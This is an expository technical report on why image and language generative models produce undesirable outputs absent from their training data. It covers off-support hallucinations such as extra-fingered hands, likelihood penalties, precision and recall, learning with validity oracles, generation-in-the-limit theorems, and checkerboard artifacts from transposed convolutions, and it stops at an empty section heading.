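# Undesirable Outputs of Generative Models That Have No Example in the Training Data

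## What it means for a bad output to have no example in the data

A generative model is a computer program that learns from a collection of examples, such as photographs, recordings or sentences, and produces new items of the same kind. A bad output does not always come from a bad example in the collection, though people tend to suspect one. In *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024) trained an image model on 5,000 photographs of real hands, taken against a plain white background as volunteers opened and closed their fingers. Some of the hands that the model generated had six, seven or eight fingers, and others had too few. The pictures were otherwise good, with none of the blurred hands that the group had thought possible. *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models* (Bhosale, Devulapally and colleagues,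 2026) describes the same photographs as showing hands with exactly five fingers. If that description is right, the training data contained no six-fingered hands.

Other outputs seem to belong with this one, such as a faint checkerboard texture across a generated face, a citation to an article that nobody wrote, or a violent picture from a model whose training images were all peaceful. Whether any of them has "no example in the data" depends on what the phrase means, which depends on how these models learn.

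### How the models learn and produce

Generative adversarial networks, or GANs, led image generation in the late 2010s. Goodfellow (2017), in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, presents them as a game between two neural networks. The generator $G$ turns a list of random numbers $z$ into an output $G(z)$. The discriminator $D$ receives a mixture of real examples and generated ones, and returns for each item an estimate, between 0 and 1, of the probability that it is real. Training adjusts $D$ so that real items score near 1 and generated items near 0, while it adjusts $G$ so that its outputs score higher:

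$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\,[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}\,[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

At the ideal end of the game, the generator's outputs have the same distribution as the data, and $D$ returns one half for every input. Goodfellow adds that the proof of convergence to this point does not apply to deep networks as people train them in practice. After training, $G$ turns fresh random numbers into an image in a single pass.

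Diffusion models have since become the standard method for images. Their training starts by ruining the examples. The program takes a photograph $x_0$, picks a noise level $t$ between 1 and some maximum $T$ (often 1,000), and mixes the photograph with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon$$

Here $\bar\alpha_t$ shrinks towards zero as $t$ rises, so at the last level almost nothing of the photograph remains. The network receives $x_t$ and $t$ and estimates $\epsilon$. Changing the sign and scale of this estimate gives an estimate of the score, the gradient of the log probability density, which points towards regions where data are denser. To produce an image, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little of the estimated noise at each step. In the ideal case, as *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains, this reverse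 process passes through the same intermediate distributions as the forward process that added the noise.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) treats pretraining, the main stage of a language model's training, as density estimation, which means fitting a probability distribution to text. Most models do this by predicting each token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. To write, the program draws a token from the predicted probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. All later predictions therefore depend partly on any wrong token, and the survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) describes how such errors compound. Developers of chat systems add further training on instructions and human ratings.

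All of these procedures are meant to learn a distribution, so their output is supposed to differ from the examples. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with a trivial model that recites randomly chosen training texts. If the texts contain no errors, the model's output contains none either, but the model fails at density estimation.

### Support, modes and the undesirable set

The training set is the finite collection of examples a model is fitted to. For the hands, it is 5,000 photographs. The data distribution is the source of those examples, and it assigns a probability to every possible output. For the hands, it can be thought of as everything the camera could have recorded if the photographers had kept inviting volunteers forever.

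The support of a distribution is the set of outputs to which it gives more than negligible probability, and an output outside that set is off-support. This definition allows for negligible probability because a bell curve never reaches zero, so under the strict mathematical definition its support includes every number. Aithal and colleagues therefore use a threshold $\epsilon$ (a different quantity from the noise above), set at zero or vanishingly small, and count an output $x$ as off-support when its density $q(x)$ falls below it. One of their test distributions mixes three narrow bell curves centred on 1, 2 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. Each curve is a mode, a cluster separated from its neighbours by a region of very low probability. They treat a number as off-support if it lies more than six standard deviations, or 0.3, from the nearest centre, so 1.5 is off-support but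 1.1 is not. A bell curve puts about two billionths of its probability beyond that distance.

The undesirable set is different because a person has to define it. *Data Redaction from Pre-trained GANs* (Kong and Chaudhuri, 2022) uses $\Omega$ for the outputs a model should not produce, which may include inconsistent, blurred, unrealistic or banned samples. A person can specify $\Omega$ by listing samples, supplying a program that accepts or rejects any output (as a compiler does for computer code), or training a classifier and choosing a cut-off. The definition does not require members of $\Omega$ to resemble anything in the training set, and Kong and Chaudhuri state that the two may have no overlap.

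### Memorized, generalized, hallucinated

Bhosale and colleagues sort every possible output into one of three regions with two thresholds. The density threshold $\epsilon$ comes first. If the data distribution gives an output a density of $\epsilon$ or less, the output is hallucinated. What remains goes through a test of distance to the nearest training example $x^{(i)}$:

$$\text{memorized if } \min_i d(x, x^{(i)}) \le \delta, \qquad \text{generalized otherwise}$$

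A generalized output is thus one that the source could well have yielded, though the training set has nothing close to it.

An output can be absent from the training set and still be valid. In one experiment, researchers trained models on 190,000 pictures of chessboards, then used a program to read the pieces off each generated picture and check them against rules such as one king and at most eight pawns per side. An ordinary diffusion model generated 190,000 boards, of which 60,842 were valid positions missing from the training set. Treating absence from the training set as a fault would mean rejecting all of these. The researchers estimate that there are around $10^{44}$ valid boards, so even an enormous training set would leave out almost all of them.

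The definition cannot be applied directly, however, because nobody can calculate the density of a photograph under the true source of photographs. Bhosale and colleagues instead use three human annotators for the hands and rule-checking programs for the chessboards, set up so that every real example passes. These substitutes measure validity, which usually but not always goes along with probability. The chess program checks the structure of a position but not whether legal moves could lead to it, so an unreachable position may pass as generalized even though a source made up of real games would never produce it.

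Pham (2026), in *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*, uses two distances instead of density. A generated image that lies very near a training image is memorized. An image that does not, but has close neighbours among the model's other outputs, is "spurious", meaning that the model generates the pattern repeatedly although the data do not contain it. An image near neither is generalized. Spurious images appear mainly at training-set sizes where a model is moving from memorizing to generalizing. Researchers can compute these distances for any image collection, but the scheme does not test plausibility, so an eight-fingered hand that appeared only once would count as generalized. The version with a density threshold fits bad outputs better, even if people can apply it only by proxy.

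### Four cases

Neither scheme accounts for what people want. An output may or may not have a near match in the training set, and someone may or may not object to it, which gives four cases.

| | Near match in the training set | No near match |
|---|---|---|
| **Acceptable** | Reproduced good output: an ordinary hand, close to one of the photographs | Welcome novelty: a valid chess position that no training board shows |
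| **Objectionable** | Reproduced bad output: an insult copied from a web page | Unwelcome novelty: a hand with eight fingers |

When a model reproduces a bad example from its training data, developers can try to fix the problem by removing that example. This report is about bad outputs that are new, so there is no example to remove. The outputs that make generative models worth having are also new, so keeping a model closer to its training examples would prevent some good outputs along with the bad ones.

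### Four meanings of "no example"

The right-hand column of the table uses the weakest meaning of the phrase, which is that the output is absent from this training set. Given a measure of distance and a threshold, one can check this by searching the set. "Outside the support of the data distribution" is a much stronger claim. An output outside the support will practically never occur in a training set drawn from that distribution, but an output can be absent from the training set and still be within the support, as the chessboards show.

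People who cannot inspect millions of items often use "no example in the data" to mean that their filter did not flag anything. This is mainly a fact about the filter. The hand photographs come from *11K Hands* (Afifi, 2017), for which three people checked the pictures by eye and discarded any that were blurred, cropped or oversaturated. Their work is good evidence that the collection contains few blurred hands, but it is no evidence about the number of fingers.

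Finally, the training data may contain all the parts of an output but no example that combines them. Aithal and colleagues trained a model on small black-and-white images that they had built, each divided into three columns. A triangle could appear only in the first column, a square only in the second and a pentagon only in the third, each with probability one half. No training image contained two squares, but the model generated some images with two. This combination is off-support because the rule that generated the data could not produce it. A new combination is not always off-support, since a chess position can combine familiar pieces in a new way and still lie well inside the support.

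Whether a bad output has an example in the data depends on how the data was collected. Kong and Chaudhuri give blurred images as an example of samples that may have no counterpart in the training data and come from a model's inductive biases, its built-in tendencies on cases outside that data. This is plausible if the model was trained on portraits that someone had checked for sharpness. But blurred faces are common in photographs gathered from the web, so for a model trained on those, a blurred face has many examples in the data and lies inside the support.

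The checkerboard pattern is a clearer case. Ordinary portraits don't have a regular grid of light and dark over a cheek, so the pattern is off-support for them, and it is not a combination of things they contain. A filter for offensive or low-quality pictures would have found no examples of it to flag in the training data. But whether a pattern is off-support depends on the distribution, and in the chess pictures every image should have a grid of light and dark squares.

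Resemblance to the training examples is not much help in identifying an invented citation. The surname, the journal and the year may all occur in the training text, with only their combination being new. A correct citation to an article published after the text was collected is new in the same way, and could be just as far from the nearest training example. Whether the invented citation is off-support depends on the source. It would have no probability under a source of error-free text, but a little under ordinary web text, which contains some wrong references like it. Someone has to look for the article to find out that the citation is false.

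The violent scene, more than the other cases, raises the question of which data distribution is meant. Suppose a developer removes every violent picture from a large collection. The filter correctly keeps a photograph of a cook with a knife and one of a man asleep on a floor, but a model might combine them into a stabbing. That picture is absent from the training set and off-support for the filtered source, but the unfiltered source gave such scenes considerable probability. Filtering therefore changes what counts as off-support, but the elements a model could combine into a violent scene remain in the data.

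### Six fingers again

The opening case needs the same check, because some people have six fingers. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Epidemiology of congenital polydactyly and syndactyly in Hunan Province, China*, counted 1,597 babies with an extra finger among 847,755 births, or 1.88 per 1,000. They give the accepted worldwide range for extra fingers or toes as 0.3 to 3.6 per 1,000.

Afifi's collection covers 190 people. At the Hunan rate, a random group of that size would include at least one person born with an extra finger about 30 per cent of the time. The true chance for this group is probably lower, since its members were adults and surgeons generally remove extra fingers early in childhood. But one such hand would supply roughly a dozen of the 5,000 training pictures. Afifi recorded whether each image shows an irregularity, so a researcher could check by counting the marked pictures.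 Until someone does, it is reasonable to believe that this training set contains no six-fingered hands, although some people do have them. Even if the set does include a six-fingered volunteer, that would not account for hands with eight fingers.

A sixth finger is not a defect by every standard. *Augmented manipulation ability in humans with six-fingered hands* reports on two members of one family whose extra fingers have their own muscles and nerves, and who use them in ways that five-fingered people cannot match. An illustrator of a medical textbook might ask for a picture of such a hand. The illustrator and a customer who wanted a normal portrait would judge that picture differently, even though the photographs and the distribution they came from would be the same for both.

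Whether an output is undesirable depends on someone's standard, but whether it is off-support depends only on the distribution and the threshold. The illustrator's six-fingered hand can be off-support for a model's training source and still be welcome. An output can also be undesirable without being off-support. In a toy case from Kong and Chaudhuri, the data follow a standard normal distribution and the undesirable set is everything at least 1.5 standard deviations from the mean. A model that reproduced this distribution perfectly would produce an undesirable output about 13 per cent of the time.

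## Why good examples alone do not rule out bad outputs

If someone has checked every example in a training set and found them all acceptable, the set shows many outputs that a model may produce, but it does not mark any output as forbidden. It also does not show whether an output missing from the set is off-support, like the eight-fingered hand, or only happens to be absent, like most valid chess positions.

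Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, make a related point with two languages, where a language is any set of strings. One language contains every possible string, and the other contains only the strings of even length. After a thousand examples, all of even length, both languages still fit. If the examples were drawn at random, the even-length language is the better guess, because a source that also produced odd-length strings would be unlikely to produce a thousand even-length ones in a row. That reasoning fails if somebody chose the strings on purpose.

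A model that produces anything new has to extend its training examples, and its inductive bias, the tendency to generalize in some ways rather than others, determines how. In a neural network, this bias results from the layout of the layers, the training method and the length of the training run, not from written rules. The new outputs are good when the bias suits the source of the examples. Otherwise, the model produces some bad outputs as readily as good ones, and a training set of good examples contains nothing to show that those outputs are bad.

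### A perfect fit only copies the data

A closer fit to the training data does not always mean fewer bad outputs and more good ones, because a model that fits a finite training set perfectly produces nothing new. For a model trained to give its examples high probability, the best possible distribution over $n$ distinct examples puts probability $1/n$ on each of them and zero on everything else.

The same is true of diffusion models, though it is harder to see. Estimating the noise in $x_t$, as a diffusion network does, amounts to estimating the clean image. If the only possible clean images are the training examples $x^{(i)}$, the estimate with the smallest average squared error is a weighted average of them:

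$$\hat x_0(x_t)=\sum_i w_i\,x^{(i)},\qquad w_i\propto \exp\left(-\frac{\|x_t-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x^{(i)}\|^2}{2(1-\bar\alpha_t)}\right)$$

Each weight reflects how likely example $i$ was to become $x_t$ after noise was added. Suppose the training set has two one-pixel images, with values $-1$ and $1$, and the noisy pixel is $0.2$. At a moderate noise level, with $\bar\alpha_t=0.5$, the weights are about 0.36 and 0.64, and the estimate is 0.28. Near the end of the process, with $\bar\alpha_t=0.99$, the odds in favour of the second image exceed $10^{17}$ to one, so the estimate is practically equal to 1. As the noise falls, the ideal program's estimate approaches a single training example, and its final output is a copy of that example.

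Neogi and Iqbal (2026), in *Information spreading in diffusion models from effective field theory*, recount Kamb and Ganguli's (2025) explanation that trained models do not behave like this because their networks cannot represent the ideal solution. A convolutional network, for instance, updates each pixel using only its neighbourhood and applies the same rule across the image. Under those constraints, the best available solution pulls each patch of the picture towards some patch of the training data, and the patches can come from different images. According to Neogi and Iqbal, this account closely matches the output of trained models, image by image. The result is specific to convolutional networks, and other designs may fall short of the ideal solution in other ways.

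New outputs and errors therefore both arise when a model departs from the optimum of its training objective. A model that reached the optimum would only copy its training examples, so it would produce neither eight-fingered hands nor new chess positions. A model that learned the true data distribution would depart from the optimum harmlessly, because its new outputs would all be ones that distribution could produce. But the training objective does not favour this solution, since the true distribution scores worse on the training set than copying does.

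### How little garbage costs

Developers detect copying by testing a model on held-out examples, which are real examples that they keep out of training. A model that only copies gives these a probability of zero, so it fails the test. The test is far less sensitive to whether a model also produces bad outputs.

The usual measure is the average of $-\ln q(x)$ over real examples $x$, where $q(x)$ is the probability that the model gives to $x$. A lower value is better, and the lowest possible value comes from a model that equals the data distribution $p$. Suppose a model is perfect except that a fraction $e$ of its output is garbage, with some distribution $g$ over things that $p$ never yields:

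$$q(x)=(1-e)\,p(x)+e\,g(x)$$

For every real example $g(x)$ is zero, so

$$-\ln q(x)=-\ln p(x)-\ln(1-e)$$

If a fraction $e$ of a model's outputs is garbage, the loss rises by exactly $-\ln(1-e)$. The rise is 0.01 nats (the unit for losses computed with natural logarithms) at 1 per cent garbage, 0.105 at 10 per cent, and 0.693 at 50 per cent. These figures are for whole outputs, so if each output is a document of 1,000 tokens, even 50 per cent garbage raises the loss by less than 0.0007 nats per token.

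Leaving out real data raises the loss much more than producing garbage does. If the model gives zero probability to any output that the source can yield, the average loss is infinite. Suppose instead that one kind of example makes up 1 per cent of the data, and the model gives it a hundredth of its proper probability and spreads the rest over the other data. The loss rises by 0.036 nats, more than three times the increase from producing 1 per cent garbage. A model that cannot fit everything will therefore usually have a lower loss if it spreads its probability too widely than if it leaves something out.

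The garbage distribution $g$ does not appear in the final formula, so the loss is the same whether the garbage is random static, hands with eight fingers or scenes of violence, provided that the source never yields them. The loss is still lowest when $e$ is zero, so garbage never improves the score by itself. The weak penalty matters because real models have limited capacity and data, and have to compromise.

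Up to a constant that does not depend on the model, the average loss equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence from $p$ to $q$, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Swapping the two distributions gives the reverse divergence:

$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_x p(x)\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\qquad\qquad D(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_x q(x)\ln\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

The reverse divergence averages over the model's own outputs, and it has the opposite weakness. A model that omits half of the data but is otherwise correct has a reverse divergence of only $\ln 2$, about 0.693. If one per cent of the model's outputs are garbage, however, the reverse divergence is infinite, because $p(x)$ is zero for those outputs. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, connect an infinite forward divergence with missing data, and a finite reverse divergence with the absence of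 invalid output.

Training directly on the reverse divergence, which might otherwise solve the problem, requires the value of $p(x)$ for each generated output. A training set contains only samples from $p$, not these values. For a generated image that resembles nothing in the set, someone would already have to know whether the source could produce it.

### Precision and recall

Producing invalid outputs and failing to produce valid ones are separate errors, and it helps to measure them separately. Strauss, Butoi and Cotterell (2026), in *Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations*, start from the standard definitions for a finite target set $T$ and a finite set $G$ of generated items:

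$$\text{precision}=\frac{|T\cap G|}{|G|}\qquad\qquad\text{recall}=\frac{|T\cap G|}{|T|}$$

If there are ten valid sentences and a program generates eight sentences, six of them valid, its precision is 75 per cent and its recall is 60 per cent. For a model that assigns probabilities, precision is the share of the model's output that lies in the support of the data, and recall is the share of the data that lies in the support of the model. The model with 1 per cent garbage has a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 1. The model that omits half of the data has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5.

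Perfect precision is easy to achieve if recall doesn't matter. Kalavasis and colleagues mention a program that only outputs "I am a language model", which is never wrong. A program that copies a clean training set also has perfect precision, but its recall is close to zero if the source can produce far more examples than the set contains, as with the chessboards.

When the target is infinite, both fractions become infinity divided by infinity, so Strauss and colleagues take limits over growing finite sets. Precision can then tend to 1 even if the program never stops making errors. For example, a program that makes errors only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on makes 19 errors in its first million outputs, and its precision tends to 1.

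Recall can be estimated with held-out real examples, but precision needs somebody who can judge a new output.

### Learning with a validity oracle

*Actively Avoiding Nonsense in Generative Models* (Hanneke, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) analyses what a learner gains from a judge that can tell whether an output is valid. It considers model error, where the true distribution is outside the family that the model can represent. In one example, the model can represent only rectangles, but the valid points form an irregular region. The maximum-likelihood choice is then the smallest rectangle that contains all the data, and much of it may lie outside the valid region. A smaller rectangle would miss some of the data but contain only valid points.

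Another example is generating formulas for LaTeX, a typesetting program that rejects formulas with unmatched braces. A model that chooses each character based only on the previous $n$ characters cannot keep track of braces opened earlier than that. It can avoid invalid formulas by never nesting braces and always closing them within $n$ characters, but then it cannot produce many valid formulas, and training on valid formulas alone provides no reason to accept that loss.

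In their setting the learner has two sources of information. It can draw random examples from $p$, all of them valid, and it can submit any output to an oracle that answers whether the output is invalid. The LaTeX compiler is one such oracle, and a person could be another. The aim is a distribution $\hat q$ that satisfies

$$\text{Loss}(\hat q)\le \text{Loss}(q^*)+\varepsilon_1\qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{Inv}(\hat q)\le\varepsilon_2$$

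where $q^*$ is the best distribution in the family that never produces anything invalid, and $\text{Inv}$ is the probability of an invalid output. The loss has a ceiling $M$, for instance $\min(M,\log 1/q(x))$. The ceiling removes the infinite penalty for omissions, so that a model can afford to leave out a difficult part of the data.

A proper learner must return a member of the original family, and this can take an enormous number of questions. Hanneke and colleagues give the example of a family in which each model outputs 0 half of the time and one other number $i$ the rest. The data consist only of zeros, and every nonzero number except one, $i^*$, is invalid. To return a valid member of the family, the learner has to find $i^*$, and it can do little better than try the numbers one after another. A learner that may return a model outside the family can output 0 every time.

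The formal proof uses outputs that consist of $d$ features, each on or off. Every real example has exactly one feature on. A hidden group contains a third of the features, and an output is valid if fewer than $d/6$ features are on or if every feature that is on belongs to the group. Each model in the family has a set of features that it turns on independently with probability 1/2, and it leaves the rest off. To come close enough to the best valid loss, the learner has to find the hidden group exactly, because adding even one outside feature to the group makes more than a quarter of the model's outputs invalid.

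Each feature appears alone equally often in the real examples, so they show that every feature is acceptable by itself but give no information about the group or about which combinations are acceptable. Questions about outputs with very few features on always get the answer "valid", and those about outputs with more than $d/3$ on always get "invalid". A question about any output in between can eliminate at most one of the $e^{d/216}$ candidate groups that Hanneke and colleagues construct, and with 10,000 features there are about $10^{20}$ candidates.

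An improper learner may return a distribution from outside the family, and it needs far fewer questions. The algorithm of Hanneke and colleagues works as follows:

1. Draw a collection of real examples and start with an empty list of invalid outputs.
2. Find the member of the family that fits the real examples best while giving zero probability to everything on the list.
3. Generate a batch of outputs from this model and ask the oracle about each one. If all are valid, return the model.
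4. Otherwise, add the invalid outputs to the list and go back to step 2, for at most $R$ rounds.
5. If no model has passed after $R$ rounds, pick one of the $R$ models at random. Generate from it, but release an output only if at least one model from a later round could also have produced it. Otherwise, release a fixed output that is known to be valid.

The filter in the last step works because the later models avoid the mistakes of the earlier ones. If a large invalid region of the chosen model also lay within another model's support, the batch in step 3 would almost certainly have included an output from it, and the list would have excluded that other model from later rounds. An invalid output that passes the filter must therefore fall into one of the small overlaps that the batch missed. The filter also blocks little real data, because it blocks a given real example only if the chosen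 model is the last one able to produce it, which can be true of at most one of the $R$ models.

The number of questions grows in proportion to $M^2\log|Q|/(\varepsilon_1^2\varepsilon_2)$, where $|Q|$ is the number of models in the family. Squaring the size of the family only doubles the number of questions, but cutting the allowed share of invalid outputs to a tenth multiplies it by ten. Checking a finished model takes even fewer questions. If 1 per cent of a model's outputs are invalid, the chance that 300 generated outputs will all be valid is less than 5 per cent.

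This result is encouraging, but it depends on demanding assumptions. The bound on computing time counts step 2 as a single operation, and nobody has an exact way to carry it out for a large neural network. Most language models also give every string a nonzero probability, so they cannot assign zero to a list of invalid outputs. And the oracle must always be right, which is possible for a compiler checking LaTeX but not for a person judging photographs.

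Hanneke and colleagues add that GANs are still subject to the limits of learning without such an oracle, even though their discriminator resembles one. The discriminator is trained to label every generated item as fake, including new items that are valid.

### Generation in the limit

The results of Hanneke and colleagues concern a learner with a limited family of models. Kleinberg and Mullainathan ask what a learner with unlimited computing time and memory could do from good examples alone. They describe a game between an algorithm and an adversary who chooses the data as unhelpfully as the rules permit. Both know a possibly infinite list of candidate languages $L_1, L_2, L_3,\dots$, each containing infinitely many strings. The adversary secretly picks one as the target $K$ and reveals its strings one at a time, in any order that eventually includes every string of $K$. After each one, the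 algorithm must output a string it has not yet seen. Nobody tells it whether that string belongs to $K$. The algorithm succeeds if, after some finite number of steps, every output from then on is a new member of $K$.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that generation is possible for every countable list of languages, meaning every list whose members one can number 1, 2, 3 and so on. Two older results had made this look unlikely. Gold (1967) studied a version of the problem in which the algorithm has to name the target language, and proved this impossible in general. Angluin (1980) then worked out exactly when it is possible, which turned out to be rare.

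An example with whole numbers, used to explain Gold's result, also shows why generating is easier than identifying the target. The candidate languages are sequences with equal steps, some of which have a smallest number and some of which extend forever in both directions. The adversary reveals 0, then $-1$ and 1, and then more and more positive numbers. If the algorithm never guesses "all integers from $-1$ upwards", the adversary continues this way forever, and the algorithm misses the target. If the algorithm does guess it, the adversary reveals $-2$ and goes back to positive numbers until the algorithm guesses "all integers from $-2$ upwards", and so on. If this never stops, the adversary reveals all the integers while the algorithm keeps making wrong guesses. An algorithm that only has to generate can output the next unseen positive number every time, and it will be right whichever language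 is the target.

The algorithm succeeds, but it never produces an unseen negative number, even if the target contains all of them. An algorithm that produced them would sometimes be wrong. Kleinberg and Mullainathan describe the same tension in their general algorithm, which keeps a series of provisional languages that fit the examples so far and narrows them as more examples arrive. Early on, it generates too broadly and makes mistakes that resemble hallucinations. Later, it may generate from an ever thinner part of the target.

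Kalavasis and colleagues proved that this conflict is unavoidable in most cases. In their version, the examples are random draws from a distribution whose support is exactly $K$. As the number of examples grows, a learning algorithm is consistent if the probability that its model can produce anything outside $K$ goes to zero, and it has breadth if the probability that its model can produce every unseen string of $K$ goes to one. For any list of languages on which Gold's naming task is impossible, no algorithm that produces token-by-token generators has both properties.

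The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that a trained model could produce exactly the strings of $K$. If the model writes one token at a time, a program can trace any given string through it and compute whether the model could ever write that string, and therefore whether the string belongs to $K$. Gold had already shown that an algorithm with this information for every string can name the target, which contradicts the assumption that naming is impossible. Kalavasis and colleagues also show that letting the model miss a finite number of valid strings does not generally help, as long as its set of possible outputs eventually stops changing.

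*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) reports that the original algorithm could end up covering a vanishing fraction of the target, but that Kleinberg and Wei have since found one that covers at least half of it for every countable list. Half is the best possible guarantee, because the algorithm may not repeat strings that the adversary has shown, and these can make up the other half. This result is compatible with the impossibility proof because it counts everything the algorithm outputs over an endless run in which it keeps receiving examples, while Kalavasis and colleagues consider what a single trained model can produce. A model that stops learning before release is closer to the case that Kalavasis and colleagues consider.

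The ban on copying accounts for much of the difficulty. Strauss and colleagues show that if an algorithm may repeat known strings for any fixed fraction of its outputs, however small, it can achieve precision and recall of 1 when the adversary reveals the whole target language. They also study an adversary who permanently withholds part of the language, which is closer to the position of a developer whose data omit most valid outputs. If the revealed strings make up a fraction $\alpha$ of the target and the algorithm must eventually stop making errors, the best known guarantee is a recall of $\alpha/2$. If the algorithm may keep making errors at a rate that shrinks to zero, the guarantee is much better for small $\alpha$ and approaches full recall as $\alpha$ approaches zero. In this setting, an algorithm reaches the unseen valid strings by risking some invalid ones.

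### What negative examples change

Kalavasis and colleagues also show that a learner can achieve both consistency and breadth for every countable list if it receives strings from outside the target, labelled as such. They take this as theoretical support for training on human feedback after pretraining.

The result depends on negative examples that eventually include every invalid string. *Safe Language Generation in the Limit* (Anastasopoulos, Ateniese and Kornaropoulos, 2026) considers a more limited supply. The adversary reveals labelled strings from the target language $K$ and from a harmful language $H$, which may overlap with $K$. The algorithm must generate new strings that belong to $K$ but not to $H$, or abstain if only finitely many such strings exist. As with an undesirable set, a string can belong to the target and still be forbidden.

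Anastasopoulos and colleagues prove that naming the safe language is impossible in general, even with these labels. In their construction, the target is all the integers, and the harmful set contains the non-negative even numbers and some run of negative numbers that starts at $-1$. Each time the algorithm's guess about where the run ends stabilizes, the adversary reveals one more negative number as harmful. A string already presented as part of the target can always turn out to be harmful later. Safe generation is easy in this example because the positive odd numbers are never harmful. But Anastasopoulos and colleagues prove separately that safe generation in general is at least as hard as naming a language from good examples, so no algorithm can do it for every list.

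This is consistent with the modest number of questions that Hanneke and colleagues require, because the two settings have different rules. In the game, the adversary decides which harmful strings to reveal and when. The learner of Hanneke and colleagues asks about its current model's outputs, so each answer concerns a mistake that the model was about to make. It is also allowed a small error rate. Asking questions also helps in the game. *Language Generation in the Limit: Noise, Loss, and Feedback* (2025) proves that unlimited membership questions make generation possible for some collections of languages where examples alone are not enough.

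### From the game to real models

*Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) describes the game as a way to separate the informational side of language generation from statistical assumptions and implementation details. This separation makes the proofs possible, but it also limits what they imply about any particular product.

The positive results give no practical limit on how much data is needed. *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) notes that the point after which errors stop can depend on both the target language and the order of the examples. *Characterizing Language Generation in the Limit* (2026) gives an exact condition for when generation is possible, including for uncountable collections, but not a bound on the number of examples needed for a given target. *Language Generation in the Limit: Complexity Barriers and Implications for Learning*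 shows that this number is infeasible even for some of the simplest families in formal language theory, such as the regular languages. So the theorem that generation is always possible does not explain why language models work as well as they do with finite data. They presumably succeed because human text is far more structured than the worst case and their inductive biases suit it.

The negative results also need careful interpretation, because Kalavasis and colleagues count a model as failing if it could produce even one invalid string, however improbable. A model that wrote one false sentence in a billion would fail this test, as would one that wrote only false sentences. They note that Kalai and Vempala proved a lower bound on how often certain models hallucinate, under extra assumptions about the data, but the impossibility theorem gives no such bound.

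The impossibility proofs also rely on languages with infinitely many strings. A digital photograph of fixed size has finitely many pixels, each with finitely many possible values, so the number of possible photographs is finite. In principle, an endless supply of good photographs would eventually include every acceptable one, and any photograph still missing would be off-support. For the chessboards, this would require around $10^{44}$ examples.

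## Rendering artifacts caused by the network's construction

The theory of generation in the limit does not cover how a program builds its output. In practice, an image network usually starts from a small grid of numbers and enlarges it in steps, and some of the operations it uses leave marks on the picture regardless of its subject. A rendering artifact is a flaw caused in this way.

A flaw's appearance does not show whether the network or the training data caused it, so rendering artifacts are defined by two tests. A rendering artifact persists when researchers train the same network on different data, and it disappears when they keep the data but change the architecture, the decoder or the sampling procedure. A flaw copied from the training examples would do the opposite. Researchers usually run only the second test, because they want to repair the network and have no reason to replace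 a good dataset. The evidence that an artifact would persist with different data is therefore often indirect.

### Checkerboards

The checkerboard texture is the best understood case. *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (Odena, Dumoulin and Olah, 2016) traced it to the transposed convolution, an operation that many networks of the time used to turn a small grid of numbers into a larger one. The layer multiplies each number in the small grid by a window of learned weights and adds the result to the larger grid. The width is the size of the window, and the stride is the distance between the starting points of neighbouring windows.

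A transposed convolution with kernel width 3 and stride 2 can turn a uniform input into a checkerboard. In one dimension, if every input and weight equals 1, the first input adds 1 to outputs 0, 1 and 2, the second to outputs 2, 3 and 4, and the third to outputs 4, 5 and 6. Outputs 2 and 4 receive two contributions while outputs 1, 3 and 5 receive one, so the values away from the ends alternate between 2 and 1. In two dimensions, the row and column counts multiply, so each output receives 4, 2 or 1 contributions, and the brightest points are four times as bright as the darkest. With width 4, every output away from the edges receives two contributions in one dimension and four in two, so the output there is uniform.

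Training could correct the uneven case. If the three weights are $a$, $b$ and $c$, a flat input of 1 produces $a+c$ at the even positions and $b$ at the odd ones, so the pattern vanishes when $b=a+c$, as with the weights ½, 1 and ½. In two dimensions there are nine weights and three such equations, which apply to every pair of input and output channels (the grids of numbers that a layer processes side by side). Odena and colleagues point out that satisfying these equations rules out many useful filters, which reduces the network's capacity, and that the pattern is hard to avoid completely in practice.

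A kernel of width 4 does not fully solve the problem either. With weights $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, the even positions receive $a+c$ and the odd ones $b+d$. These sums are equal when every weight is 1, but they can diverge during training. Odena and colleagues found that networks with even overlap often learn weights that produce a milder checkerboard.

In a GAN, the gradients that train the generator can themselves contain a checkerboard pattern, because they pass backwards through the discriminator, and the backward pass through a convolution is a transposed convolution. Odena and colleagues tested generators with no built-in tendency for or against checkerboards. The artifacts were strong when the discriminator's first layer had a stride of 2 and very mild when the first layer was ordinary.

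Their remedy is to separate enlarging from filtering. The network first copies each value into two neighbouring positions (nearest-neighbour resizing) and then slides an ordinary filter with weights $a$, $b$, $c$ over the result. Written as a single operation, this is a transposed convolution of width 4 with the weights

$$(c,\;\; b+c,\;\; a+b,\;\; a)$$

On a flat input, the even and odd positions both receive $a+b+c$ for any values of the three weights, so the network no longer has to learn and maintain this equality during training.

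When Odena and colleagues used transposed convolutions in the last two layers of a GAN, the images showed checkerboard patterns at two scales. Using one only in the last layer removed the coarser pattern, and using resizing in every layer removed both. The first two designs produced checkerboards even before training, when their weights were still random, and the third did not. The untrained networks had seen no data, so the data could not have caused their checkerboards. The evidence is example pictures rather than measurements, but the arithmetic predicts the same result, and style-transfer networks, which are not GANs, behaved the same way.

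The training data can still affect how visible the checkerboard pattern is. A layer can produce the average colour by adding a learned constant, which is unaffected by the uneven overlap between windows. The transposed convolution must contribute more for colours further from the average, so the pattern is most visible in areas of strong colour, such as bright red. Training on greyish photographs would make the pattern fainter but would not remove its cause.

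### Unwanted frequencies in sound and images

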